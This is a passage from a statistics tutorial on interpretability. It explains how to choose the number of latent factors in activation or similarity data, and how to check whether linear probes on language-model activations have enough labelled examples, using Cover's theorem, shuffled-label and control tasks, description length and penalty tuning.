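Researchers often summarise a network's activations with a square table of similarities between items. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, explain why hiding entries of such a table may not work for choosing the number of factors. Suppose the true rank is one, and an item has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to a second item and 0.5 to a third. These entries determine that the similarity between the second and third items is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so hiding it from the model achieves nothing.

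A similarity matrix of n items and rank r has nr − r(r − 1)/2 free parameters. For 100 items and rank 5, that is 490 parameters, while 5-fold cross-validation trains on 3,960 of the 4,950 pairs. Mahner and colleagues prove that, without noise, enough observed entries generally determine the hidden ones. The validation error is then zero at the true rank and at every higher rank, so minimizing it doesn't identify the true rank.

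How much this matters depends on whether the noise is independent across entries. If it is, the noise in the hidden entries can't be predicted from the visible ones, and too high a rank still raises the error. Owen and Perry assume noise of this kind, and they expect hiding scattered entries to work, though with some tendency to overfit. But similarities computed from activations share their noise. A disturbance in one sentence's activations changes that sentence's similarity to every other sentence, so a model can learn the disturbance from the visible entries and predict it in the hidden ones. The warning therefore applies more to similarities derived from features than to separately collected human judgements.

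The number of folds adds another problem. Five folds train on 80% of the observed pairs and ten folds on 90%, which can change the chosen rank. The remedy of Mahner and colleagues is to fix the training fraction in advance:

1. Find the smallest fraction q of pairs that preserves at least 90% of the stable large-scale structure of the matrix, as measured by its leading eigenvalues.
2. Keep a random share of the pairs equal to q × K/(K − 1), or 0.95 if that is smaller, and set the rest aside.
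3. Run ordinary K-fold cross-validation on the pairs kept.

With q = 0.7, the analyst keeps 87.5% of the pairs for five folds and 77.8% for ten, so each fit trains on 70% of all pairs.

The procedure solves the fold problem unless the cap of 0.95 applies, but it may not stop the leak. For 1,854 images described by CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, q was 0.71 and the chosen rank was 40. Each fit had about 1.2 million training pairs, roughly 17 times the number of free parameters at that rank. In simulations, the procedure came closer to the true rank than parallel analysis (described next) or looking for the bend in a plot of eigenvalues, but the simulations used similarity matrices, which Mahner and colleagues designed the method for. They also warn that surplus dimensions can look meaningful while describing only noise, so being able to name a dimension is weak evidence that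 it is real.

### Comparing eigenvalues with noise

Spectral methods count the eigenvalues that are too large to be noise. An old rule, often named after Kaiser and Guttman, standardises the columns to variance 1 and keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should explain more variance than a single column does. With unlimited rows, unrelated columns would have eigenvalues of exactly 1.

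With few rows they spread out. PCA searches for the direction in which the sample varies most, and with many columns to combine, some direction varies a lot by chance. For independent noise of variance 1 in a large table, the largest eigenvalue is close to

(1 + √(p/n))²

The noise edge, (1 + √(p/n))², is 2.9 at p/n = 0.5 and 4 at p/n = 1. If p is at most n, the smallest eigenvalue is close to (1 − √(p/n))², which reaches zero at p = n. Its eigenvector is the direction with almost no variation that made least squares fail in section 2, so the same spreading of the eigenvalues causes both that failure and the large noise eigenvalues here.

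About 42% of noise eigenvalues lie above 1 when p/n = 0.5, so keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 would give about 21 factors for 100 rows and 50 columns of pure noise. Plotting the eigenvalues in order and looking for a bend isn't much safer, because noise eigenvalues also slope downward.

Horn's parallel analysis replaces the cutoff of 1 by what noise produces in a table of the same size:

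1. Standardise the columns and compute the eigenvalues of the table, from largest to smallest.
2. Make a random table with the same n and p, either from independent Gaussian numbers or by shuffling each column separately. Shuffling keeps each column's distribution but destroys the relations between columns.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the random table in the same order.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and take the average for each position, or the 95th percentile for a stricter test.
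5. Keep components from the top for as long as each real eigenvalue is above the random value at its position.

For 50 models and 20 benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue from random data averages roughly 2.4. The noise edge is somewhat higher, at 2.66, because it is calculated for very large tables. Parallel analysis is therefore better for small tables.

A strong first factor can hide weaker ones from parallel analysis. The eigenvalues of 20 standardised columns add up to 20. If the first is 10 and the second is 1.9, the other 18 average only 0.45. Noise at that level would produce eigenvalues up to about 0.45 × 2.66 = 1.2, so the second factor is clearly above the noise. But parallel analysis would keep only the first factor, because the random tables have no strong factor and spread the full 20 over noise, which makes their second eigenvalue about 2.1. The analyst can correct this by removing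 the first component and comparing what is left with shuffled versions of itself.

Shuffling entries individually when the rows aren't independent has the opposite effect and keeps too many factors. For the 300 sentences made from 30 originals, it gives the noise eigenvalues of 300 independent rows, which are too low. Averaging the rows from each original first and analysing the resulting 30 rows is safer.

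### Factors too weak to see

Some real factors leave no trace in the eigenvalues. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every column and a factor adds variance d along its own direction, so that the true variance there, the factor's population strength, is 1 + d. Onatski (2007), whose results Owen and Perry use, showed what happens in large tables. If 1 + d is above

1 + √(p/n)

the factor produces a sample eigenvalue near (1 + d)(1 + p/(nd)), which lies beyond the noise edge. If 1 + d is below this limit, the largest eigenvalue stays at the noise edge, as if the factor didn't exist.

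At p/n = 0.5, the limit is 1.71. A factor of strength 3 shows up as an eigenvalue of about 3.75, while one of strength 1.5 doesn't show up. For 4,096 activations recorded on 300 sentences, p/n is about 14, the noise edge is 22 and the limit is 4.7. These last figures are only a guide, because the noise in real activations isn't equal and independent.

A factor above the limit may still be badly estimated. In a table with as many columns as rows, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true loadings is about 1 − 1/d, where a value of 1 is a perfect match. It is 0.33 for d = 1.5 and 0.67 for d = 3. An analyst can therefore correctly conclude that another factor exists but misidentify which columns belong to it.

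Cross-validation has a higher detection limit because it fits the model to only part of the table, D. With two groups of rows and two of columns, D has half the rows and half the columns. The ratio p/n stays the same but d is halved, so a factor needs d above 2√(p/n) to show up in D. With three groups of each, a factor needs d above 1.5√(p/n).

### When the best rank is below the true one

A factor can be real and detectable but still make predictions worse. Measure the error by the squared distance between the fitted table and the table without noise, divided by n. Leaving a factor out costs d. From Onatski's limits, keeping it costs

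1 + p/n + 3p/(nd)

The first two terms are the error from estimating n scores and p loadings from noisy data, and the last term grows when the factor is weak and its direction uncertain. In a table with p = n, a factor with d = 2 adds 2 to the error if left out and 3.5 if kept. Keeping a factor in such a table reduces the error only when d is above 3.

| p/n | Noise edge | Strength needed to leave a separate eigenvalue | Strength needed to improve the fit |
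|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 1.32 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 2.66 | 1.63 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.91 | 1.71 | 3.19 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

A factor's strength here is 1 + d, and the noise has variance 1. For 50 models and 20 benchmarks (p/n = 0.4), a factor of strength between 1.63 and 3 belongs in the true model but not in the model that predicts best.

Owen and Perry simulated 1,000 by 1,000 tables with 50 factors of equal strength (d = 2). The rank with the lowest error was zero in all ten runs. Holding out 500 by 500 blocks also gave a rank of zero. Holding out 200 by 200 blocks gave an average rank of 42.6. This was the closest of any method to the true rank of 50, but it had the largest error of the six methods compared. When the factors were ten times as strong, the best rank was 50, and nearly every method found it.

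Part of the error comes from keeping each component at full size. The sample eigenvalue overstates the factor's strength, so the fitted component is too large as well as slightly off in direction. For d = 2 and p = n, shrinking the component to a third of its size lowers its error from 3.5 to 1.5, which is less than the error from leaving it out. With the right amount of shrinkage, any factor above the detection limit improves the fit at least slightly. As with ridge regression, an analyst who only wants predictions can gain more from shrinking components than from finding the exact number to keep.

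### Which method for which aim

| Aim or data | Method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Remove noise from a complete table | Block validation with two or three groups of rows and of columns | It drops real but weak factors. In small tables, also try smaller blocks. |
| Predict missing entries | Hide scattered entries and fit the rest | Use several starting points. The rank may come out too high. |
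| Count the factors that stand out from noise | Parallel analysis with shuffled columns, repeated after removing a strong first factor | It can't find factors below the detection limit. |
| Count factors when noise differs between columns | Factor analysis scored by held-out likelihood | It needs enough rows to estimate a noise variance for every column. |
| Find the dimensions behind a similarity matrix | Hide entries with a fixed training fraction | Shared noise can still leak into the hidden entries. |
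| Reduce the inputs to a later predictor, such as a probe | Choose k by the predictor's own cross-validation | The chosen k says little about the true number of factors. |

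## Checking whether a probe has enough labelled examples

The linear probe in the first section classified 300 sentences perfectly even after the researcher had shuffled their labels. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem counts the labellings that a flat boundary can separate, which she can use to work out how many sentences she needs before a perfect training score is evidence. Accuracy on held-out sentences is better evidence, but it also needs checking.

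### Cover's theorem

There are 2ⁿ ways to give n points one of two labels each. Suppose a linear probe has p weights, counting the intercept, and no p of the points lie on a common boundary. Cover's term for this condition is general position. Then

separable labellings = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

A probe that reads two activations has three weights, and its boundary is a line. For six points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 separable labellings out of 64, so a line can separate random labels with probability one half. For four points, a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. If the four points form a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which neighbouring corners always have different labels.

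The proof adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the existing points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. It stays separable with either label if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly changes only the new point's label. A boundary that must pass through a given point has one fewer free weight. The count for n + 1 points and p weights is therefore the count for n points and p weights plus the count for n points and p − 1 weights. With three weights, this gives 2, 4, 8, 14, 22 and 32 labellings for one to six points.

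Dividing the formula by 2ⁿ gives the chance that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most p − 1 heads. This chance is 1 when n is at most p, and exactly one half when n = 2p. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, mention that physicists know the limit of two points per dimension as the Gardner capacity. For large probes the change is abrupt. With 4,096 activations and an intercept:

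| Labelled examples | Chance that random labels are separable |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |

A perfect training score on 8,000 examples is therefore no evidence that the labels are related to the activations. With 10,000 independent examples, random labels are almost never separable, so a perfect score would rule out chance. But if the 10,000 rows are ten paraphrases each of 1,000 originals, the number of independent examples is closer to 1,000.

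An imperfect training score can also be misleading. When least squares fits p weights to n examples with random labels of +1 and −1, each fitted value is p/n times its own label plus noise from the other labels. The training accuracy is then about Φ(√(p/(n − p))), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For 4,097 weights, this is 80% with 10,000 examples, 63% with 40,000 and 54% with 400,000.

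Real activations may violate the condition of general position. Two identical activation vectors with different labels make separation impossible. If some activations are exact linear combinations of others, p should count only the independent directions. Directions with very little variance still count in full, but a probe that relies on them needs very large weights. A probe with a penalty on large weights may therefore not reach a perfect training score even where Cover's formula allows one.

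### When the labels carry signal

Cover's result assumes labels that are unrelated to the points. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended it to labels that follow a logistic model with Gaussian features of any covariance. For balanced labels, separation sets in when p/n exceeds

the minimum over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²]

Here Z is a standard Gaussian variable, and V is the true score (scaled to variance 1) multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). If the score predicts the label well, V is usually positive. Without any signal, V is symmetric around zero, so the expectation is half the average of (tV − Z)², or (1 + t²)/2. Its minimum, at t = 0, is one half, which is Cover's limit. As the signal grows, the minimum falls towards zero.

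Evaluating the formula numerically gives these limits:

| Accuracy of the true weights on new examples | Separation sets in at p/n | Examples at that ratio, for 4,096 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no signal) | 0.50 | 8,200 |
| 78% | 0.345 | 11,900 |
| 87% | 0.22 | 18,500 |

Uneven classes have a similar effect. Candès and Sur calculate a limit of 0.255 when 90% of the labels are positive and no label depends on the features, which means about 16,000 examples for 4,096 activations. They checked this limit by simulating 50 datasets of 4,000 samples at each of many ratios. The classes overlapped in every dataset with a ratio below 0.24 and were separable in every dataset with a ratio above 0.28.

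*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves that models for yes-or-no outcomes other than the logistic model have the same kind of abrupt limit, and it covers a wider family of feature distributions. Network activations may still fall outside that family, so an analyst should test her data for separation.

### What separation does to logistic regression

Logistic regression has no finite solution on separable data. For example, a probe might have a single weight w and two training examples, one labelled "false" with input −1 and one labelled "true" with input 1. The total log loss is 2 ln(1 + e^−w), which is 0.63 at w = 1, 0.013 at w = 5 and 0.00009 at w = 10. A larger weight always lowers the loss, so no finite weight minimizes it. In practice the software stops at some large weight that depends on its settings, and the probe then gives nearly every example a probability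 close to 0 or 1. Adding a ridge penalty restores a finite solution.

Statisticians have developed corrections for the bias of unpenalised logistic coefficients when the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of samples. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that these corrections apply only when the classes overlap.

Candès and Sur test for separation with a linear program, a type of optimisation that standard software solves reliably. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it looks for an intercept b₀ and weights b that

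maximise Σ yᵢ(b₀ + xᵢ·b), with every term at least 0 and every coefficient between −1 and 1

Setting all coefficients to zero satisfies the conditions and gives a total of zero, so the maximum is at least zero. If the maximum is above zero, some boundary has no example on its wrong side, and logistic regression has no finite solution.

Gao and colleagues used a quicker test to find that 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer were separable, the result given in the first section. They standardised the activations, trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that finds the widest gap between the classes) with each of three very weak penalties, and counted a layer as separable if any of the three classifiers made no training errors. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers on a dataset of factual statements to all 28 on one of sarcastic headlines. A simpler algorithm, the perceptron,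 separated 144 of the 168 combinations. Some of the support vector machines gave convergence warnings, and Gao and colleagues treat the test as a diagnostic signal rather than proof. A run that stops early can miss a boundary that exists, so the true number may be higher than 152.

### Shuffled labels

Held-out accuracy avoids the problem that Cover's theorem describes, but an analyst still needs to know what score her procedure would reach if the labels and activations were unrelated. She can measure it directly:

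1. Keep the activations and shuffle the labels. Shuffle between originals, so that all versions of one sentence still share a label.
2. Repeat every step that used the labels, including the choice of penalty and layer.
3. Record the held-out score.
4. Do this at least 99 times. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels, divided by one plus the number of shuffles.

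If none of 99 shuffles matches the real score, the p-value is 0.01.

*Before the Choice* compares a probe with probes trained on shuffled targets. A language model reads the rules of a small graph and picks one of two first moves, and the probe tries to identify a state on the path the model didn't pick. The probe was right on both graphs in 2.0% of 293 pairs, the same rate as the best of three probes trained on shuffled targets. A predictor that used no activations, only seven features of the text and the model's choice, reached 19.5%. A probe could therefore beat the shuffled-target probes by a wide margin without finding anything that couldn't be predicted from the prompt, so text-only baselines are worth including.

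The same study shows why measuring chance is safer than assuming it. In a later experiment, the right answer switched between the two graphs of a pair, and the original plan was to compare the share of pairs with two correct answers to an assumed chance rate of 25%. But a decoder with no information about the answer gets both graphs right half the time if it always gives them opposite answers. The planned test found an effect in every simulated dataset from such a decoder. Before collecting any activations, the study replaced it with a test that scores single graphs and randomly flips the sign of each family's result. The new test gave false positives about 2.5% of the time or less, as intended.

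### Control tasks

When labels are shuffled, nothing the probe learns in training helps on the test set. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead give each word the same random label in training and test sentences, so a probe can score well by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a nonlinear part-of-speech probe scores 97% on real tags and 92% on random ones, while a linear probe scores 96% and 70%. The nonlinear probe could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising a tag for each word, so its 97% is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, did little to widen the gap between real and random accuracy for nonlinear probes, but some other restrictions did.

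When a probe predicts a property of whole sentences, the analyst can assign random labels by a feature that groups of sentences share. If a dataset contains many statements about each city, for example, every statement about Paris gets the same random label. A high score on this control means that the probe can recognise cities. If the analyst splits the data so that no city appears in both the training and test sets, memorising cities no longer helps, and the control score should drop to chance.

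### Learning curves

Neither of these checks shows whether more examples would help. For that, the analyst can train the probe on increasing amounts of data:

1. Set aside a fixed test set of whole clusters.
2. Train on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the remaining clusters, choosing the penalty afresh each time.
3. Average over several random draws, since small training sets give noisy results.

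If the score is still rising at the largest training-set size, a poor result may be due to too few examples. The penalty matters here because the accuracy of an unpenalised least-squares probe can fall as the number of examples approaches the number of parameters.

The rising control score from *Before the Choice* in the first section comes from a curve like this. The control tests whether the probe can do a task that should be easy, which is to pick, from twelve candidates, a state that follows directly from the model's chosen action. Guessing would score 0.083. At the last of the curve's three points, the probe scored 0.752 with 852 training graphs, and there were still more than six activation dimensions per graph.

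The study had set a minimum score of 0.80 for this control in advance. The probe scored at chance (0.479) on the real question, about the path not taken. Because the control had failed, the study classed this result as inconclusive. It then added 3,000 graphs. The control score rose to 0.886 on graph families the probe had never seen, and the score on the real question was 0.521, still not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.18). Because the control had now passed, this second result is some evidence that there was nothing for the probe to find, though only for this type of probe and this way of presenting the graphs.

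A learning curve also allows a rough forecast. On this curve, the control's distance from a perfect score fell from 0.606 to 0.379 to 0.248, a drop of a little over a third with each doubling of the data. At that rate, another doubling would have brought the score to about 0.84. Such forecasts assume that the curve doesn't level off, so they are more useful for deciding whether to collect more data than for predicting a final score.

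### The description length of a probe

Two properties can reach the same final accuracy even though the probe learns one from far fewer examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that takes this into account. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their online version works in blocks:

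1. Send the first block of labels without a probe, at one bit per label if there are two equally likely labels.
2. Train the probe on all labels sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability q costs log₂(1/q) bits.
4. Repeat until all labels have been sent, and add up the bits.

The receiver can train the same probe on the same labels, so the sender doesn't need to transmit any weights. The table compares two hypothetical properties with 800 labels each. The probabilities are those the probe typically gives to the correct label.

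| Labels sent | Probability, property A | Bits | Probability, property B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.60 | 74 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.75 | 83 | 0.55 | 172 |
| 401–800 | 0.90 | 61 | 0.90 | 61 |
| Total | | 318 | | 433 |

The probe ends up predicting both properties equally well, but the labels for property B take 115 more bits to encode because the probe needs more examples to learn that property. Without a probe, either set of labels would take 800 bits.

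Voita and Titov report that accuracy often fails to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, or real labels from random ones, unless the analyst restricts the probe or its training data. Description length separated them more clearly and was more stable. Unlike the description lengths in the section on selection criteria, the online code doesn't count coefficients, so it works when p exceeds n. The probe does need a penalty, because an unpenalised probe trained on a separable block gives almost every label a probability near 0 or 1, and a single confident mistake can then add hundreds of bits to the code length.

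### Untrained networks and random features

An analyst can test whether training made a property readable by running the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. The comparison should use the same examples, a penalty tuned separately for each network, and several random seeds. Probes on untrained networks often do well because random weights pass on much of the information in the input.

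In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues mentioned in the first section, a probe on an untrained network recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly. The network received the two quantities only through 256 random cosine waves, so each of its features was a random curved function of them. With enough such functions, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth target. The forward R², the share of the hidden quantities' variance that a linear probe recovers, can therefore be close to 1 even when the network is untrained.

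Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also measure the reverse R², the share of the features' variance that a linear function of the hidden quantities can explain. Suppose a network has two features. One equals the property of interest and has variance 1, and the other is unrelated to it and has variance 9. The forward R² is 1, because the probe can use the first feature alone. The reverse R² is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A single quantity could reach at most 0.9 in this network, which is the larger feature's share of the variance, so the property is far from dominating the representation.

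By this measure, the simulation gave about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for the one trained with a penalty on the weights. Training without the penalty gave only 0.78, although the forward R² was still 1.000. A probe can therefore have high held-out accuracy whether the property dominates the representation or accounts for a small part of it.

Kutluozen and colleagues present the reverse measure as a necessary condition, so a low value rules out a representation that is mostly linear in the chosen quantities, but a high value doesn't prove one. A network that encodes a property faithfully along a curve would also score low. They tested six pretrained vision networks and found more structure than in random features, but much less than in a representation made up mainly of the probed quantities.

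### Should a probe be weak or strong?

Hewitt and Liang recommend selective probes, which usually means weak ones. A strong probe can learn the task from its labels, in which case its success is due to the probe and not to the network. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommend the opposite. They treat probing as an estimate of how much information the activations contain about a property, and every probe gives a lower bound:

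information ≥ entropy of the labels − expected log loss on new examples

with all three in bits. For balanced yes-or-no labels the entropy is 1 bit. A probe with a log loss of 0.4 shows that the activations contain at least 0.6 bits about the label, and a stronger probe with a loss of 0.3 shows at least 0.7. On this view, a weak probe only makes the estimate worse, and its failure is easily mistaken for missing information.

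A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain any information about the label that the sentence lacks. A strong enough probe would do at least as well on the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and propose comparing the activations with a simpler representation, such as word vectors that ignore context. Defenders of weak probes can still argue that how easily a later layer could use the information matters more than the total amount. But being readable by a linear probe is only one notion of ease, and later layers are not linear.

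The original probe in *Before the Choice* was too weak. It represented each candidate state by a fixed word vector and couldn't identify even the states that the prompt named, so its failure on the path not taken was uninformative. A better probe, which used the network's own activations for each candidate, was right on both graphs in about 69% of pairs. However, only two states were possible at that point in the graph, one on each path, and a control that identified the state on the chosen path and then picked the other one reached 82%. A weaker probe wouldn't have solved this problem, so the task had to be redesigned to make elimination impossible.

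The study also compared its probe with a control that had the same number of parameters. That control scored 0.40, while a linear control scored 0.57. Matching parameter counts therefore doesn't make a comparison fair, and comparing a probe with the strongest control available is safer.

When labelled examples are scarce, the two recommendations mostly agree. The lower bound uses the loss on new examples, which is high for a probe with far more weights than the data support. With 300 sentences, a quadratic probe with 131,841 weights would probably give a looser bound than a well-penalised linear one, so the linear probe would be better by Pimentel and colleagues' own criterion. The choice between weak and strong probes matters once examples are plentiful, and an analyst can then report both, each with its score on the control task and on an untrained network.

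## Setting a probe's penalty, dimension and layer

An analyst with enough labelled examples still has to choose a kind of probe, the strength of its penalty and the layer it reads. The table lists six kinds of probe for activations with 4,096 dimensions, roughly in order of how much they can fit.

| Probe | Fitted numbers | What it assumes | When it does well with few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
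| Difference of class means | 4,097 | Noise is similar in all activations and independent between them | With a few dozen labels, or when a stable direction matters most |
| Ten selected activations | 11, plus the choice of ten | A few activations carry the property | When other data already show which ones |
| Linear probe on the top 50 principal components | 51 | The property lies along directions of high variance | When unlabelled text is plentiful |
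| Linear probe on all activations, with a ridge penalty | 4,097 | A weighted sum with many small weights predicts the property | In most cases |
| Polynomial probe of degree 2 and rank 1 | 8,194 | The square of one weighted sum also matters | Rarely |
| Network with 16 hidden units | 65,569 | The property depends on the activations in some smooth, nonlinear way | Rarely |

### Class means and selected activations

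For the first probe, the analyst subtracts the average activation vector of one class from that of the other. She classifies a new sentence by projecting its activation onto this difference vector and checking which side of the midpoint between the two averages it falls on. The probe has as many weights as the ridge-penalised one, but each is a difference between two averages, so it can't adjust one weight to make up for another.

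Suppose one activation is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, plus a disturbance with a standard deviation of 2, and a second activation contains only the same disturbance. The class means differ only in the first activation, and a probe that uses it alone is right 69% of the time. Subtracting the second activation from the first would give the right answer every time, but that combination can't be determined from the class means alone.

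When its assumption holds, the method's accuracy has a simple formula. If the noise is independent with variance 1, the classes are balanced and D is the distance between the true class means, then

accuracy on new sentences ≈ Φ(D² / (2√(D² + 4p/n)))

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The term 4p/n comes from errors in the estimated means. If the true direction would classify 99% of sentences correctly, class means from 300 examples reach about 89%, and from 3,000 examples about 98%. With independent activations and only 300 examples, even class means would fit almost all shuffled labels in training.

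A probe on ten activations has only 11 weights, but there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose ten activations out of 4,096. An analyst who searches for the best ten with 300 labels can easily find a set that fits by chance. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* selected activations with a lasso penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of each weight and so sets most weights to exactly zero. About ten activations, or 0.01% of those in all layers, were enough for a probe to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well. Random subsets also carried some signal, but the selected ones did better, and their advantage grew as the subsets got smaller. The training set had roughly 80,000 sentences, so the result doesn't show that 300 labels would be enough to identify such a small set.

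### What the penalty does

On separable data, larger weights always lower the logistic loss, but with a ridge penalty their cost eventually exceeds the gain. The previous section's probe with one weight w and two examples, at −1 and 1, now minimises

ln(1 + e^−w) + (λ/2)w²

The best weight is 1.63 for a penalty of λ = 0.1, 3.36 for λ = 0.01 and 5.25 for λ = 0.001. The probe then assigns probabilities of 0.84, 0.97 and 0.995 to the correct labels, so the penalty also determines the probe's confidence.

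With many activations, the penalty changes the direction of the weights too. Setting the slope of the penalised loss to zero gives

λw = average of (yᵢ − qᵢ)xᵢ

where xᵢ is an example's activation vector, yᵢ its label (0 or 1) and qᵢ the probability the probe gives to label 1. Under a very strong penalty, every qᵢ stays close to the overall share of positive labels. All examples in a class then count equally, and the weights point along the difference of class means. Under a very weak penalty, yᵢ − qᵢ is almost zero for most examples, so the few hardest ones determine the direction. Tuning λ therefore moves the probe between averaging over all examples and relying on a handful.

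### Tuning the penalty

RAPTOR, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, is a ridge-penalised logistic probe with a fixed tuning procedure. For each layer:

1. Split the examples into about 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.
2. Compute each activation's mean and standard deviation on the training part only, and use them to standardise all three parts.
3. Fit the probe with 100 penalties, from λ = 10,000/n down to 0.01/n, where n is the number of training examples.
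4. Keep the penalty with the highest validation accuracy. In a tie, keep the strongest.
5. Refit on the training and validation parts together, with λ multiplied by the old sample size divided by the new one.
6. Divide each weight by its activation's standard deviation to get a direction in the original activations, and scale the direction to length 1.

Without step 2, the penalty would fall more heavily on activations that vary little, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. Using only the training part keeps information about the other examples out of the fit. Step 5 corrects λ in the same way as after K-fold cross-validation. The factor is 0.8 because the refit has 1.25 times as many examples.

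Gao and colleagues compared five methods on six language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets. They chose the best layer by validation accuracy and averaged over five random splits. The fixed-penalty probe used λ = 1/n, also rescaled for the refit. GCS treats a concept as a distribution over directions, and xRFM is a nonlinear method. The last column shows how similar a method's directions remain when the training data change slightly, where 1 means identical. It covers three of the models and gives the median of the layer averages.

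| Method | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy averaged over layers | Direction stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.64% | 81.85% | 0.90 |
| xRFM | 86.37% | 81.88% | 0.70 |
| GCS | 84.89% | 78.49% | 0.95 |
| Fixed penalty | 83.56% | 78.33% | 0.81 |
| Class means | 82.68% | 74.70% | 0.99 |

Tuning the penalty gained 3.08 points over the fixed penalty at the best layer, and RAPTOR was 3.96 points above class means. A fixed penalty can do worse than class means, which have nothing to tune. On CommonClaim, a dataset of general claims, class means beat the fixed penalty in all six models, by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

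The comparison with xRFM is much closer and depends on how the data are split. On CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, RAPTOR led xRFM by 1.94 points with random splits. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about the same subject on one side of the split, the lead fell to 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.61. Both methods became more accurate under the grouped split. One possible reason is that a subject can have both true and false statements, so with random splits, a probe that memorises a subject's label from training can misclassify that subject's statements in the test set.

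### Accurate probes and stable directions

To measure stability, Gao and colleagues dropped a random 20% of the training and validation examples, refitted the probe and repeated this 20 times. They then averaged the absolute cosine between pairs of directions. On average across layers, class means were the most stable of the five methods but the least accurate.

The cosines are hard to interpret in absolute terms because any two runs share about 80% of their examples. For class means, this overlap would produce a cosine of about 0.8 even with random labels. Probes trained on separate datasets would probably be less similar.

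Gao and colleagues also analyse an idealised model with independent Gaussian activations. A probe's weight vector has a component of length α along the true direction and a component of length σ perpendicular to it. Accuracy depends on the weights only through the ratio α/σ, and the cosine similarity between two probes trained on separate samples is about α²/(α² + σ²). Both increase with α/σ, so a more accurate probe is also more stable in this model.

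Real activations are correlated, so a method can make the same mistake in every sample. In the example with the disturbance, class means always point along the first activation, 45 degrees from the best direction, so they have a stability of 1 despite being wrong. A rule that ignored the data and always returned the same direction would be just as stable.

For prediction, the analyst should therefore choose the probe with the lowest error on new examples. Stability matters more if she wants to use the direction itself, for example to steer a model by adding the direction to its activations, but the more stable method doesn't always steer better. GCS was more stable than RAPTOR, yet its directions had a weaker effect in a steering test by Gao and colleagues. Another language model rated how strongly 160 film reviews expressed the intended sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating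 was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with directions from GCS and 2.88 with directions from RAPTOR. The test didn't include class means.

### Principal components before probing

Another way to limit a probe is to fit a linear probe to only the top m principal components of the activations. PCA doesn't use labels, so the analyst can compute the components from any amount of unlabelled text. With 20,000 sentences instead of 300, the idealised detection limit from the section on latent factors falls from about 4.7 times the noise variance to about 1.45 times.

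The saving can be large. Suppose that the noise is independent between components, and rescale each component so that its noise has variance 1. If the best direction is 99% accurate, the formula for class means gives the following accuracies with 300 labels:

| Components used | Share of the squared class difference they contain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 100% | 89% |
| Top 50 | 100% | 99% |
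| Top 50 | 50% | 94% |
| Top 50 | 25% | 86% |
| Top 50 | 0% | 50% |

Dropping components can improve accuracy even if it discards half of the squared difference between the classes. The last row is the worrying case, where the 50 directions of greatest variance might reflect topic, length and style, while truth shifts the activations along a direction that hardly varies. PCA then removes the property before the probe is trained, so adding labels can't recover it. A ridge penalty is safer because it shrinks the probe's weights along low-variance directions without setting them to zero.

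With 300 examples, an unpenalised logistic probe on 150 components can often separate even random labels, so the analyst should use fewer than about 30 components or add a ridge penalty.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of probe, including unpenalised logistic regression on up to 100 principal components, on 113 binary classification datasets. With up to 1,024 training examples, ridge-penalised logistic regression on all activations most often had the highest test AUC. The comparison doesn't show whether PCA was less often best because it discarded low-variance directions or because some of its fits used too many components.

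### Sparse autoencoder latents as inputs

A probe can also use the features of a sparse autoencoder, called latents, as input instead of the activations. Like PCA, a sparse autoencoder learns from unlabelled text. If one latent matched the property of interest, a probe might need very few labels to find it.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, using autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each dataset, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic probe to them with a lasso penalty.

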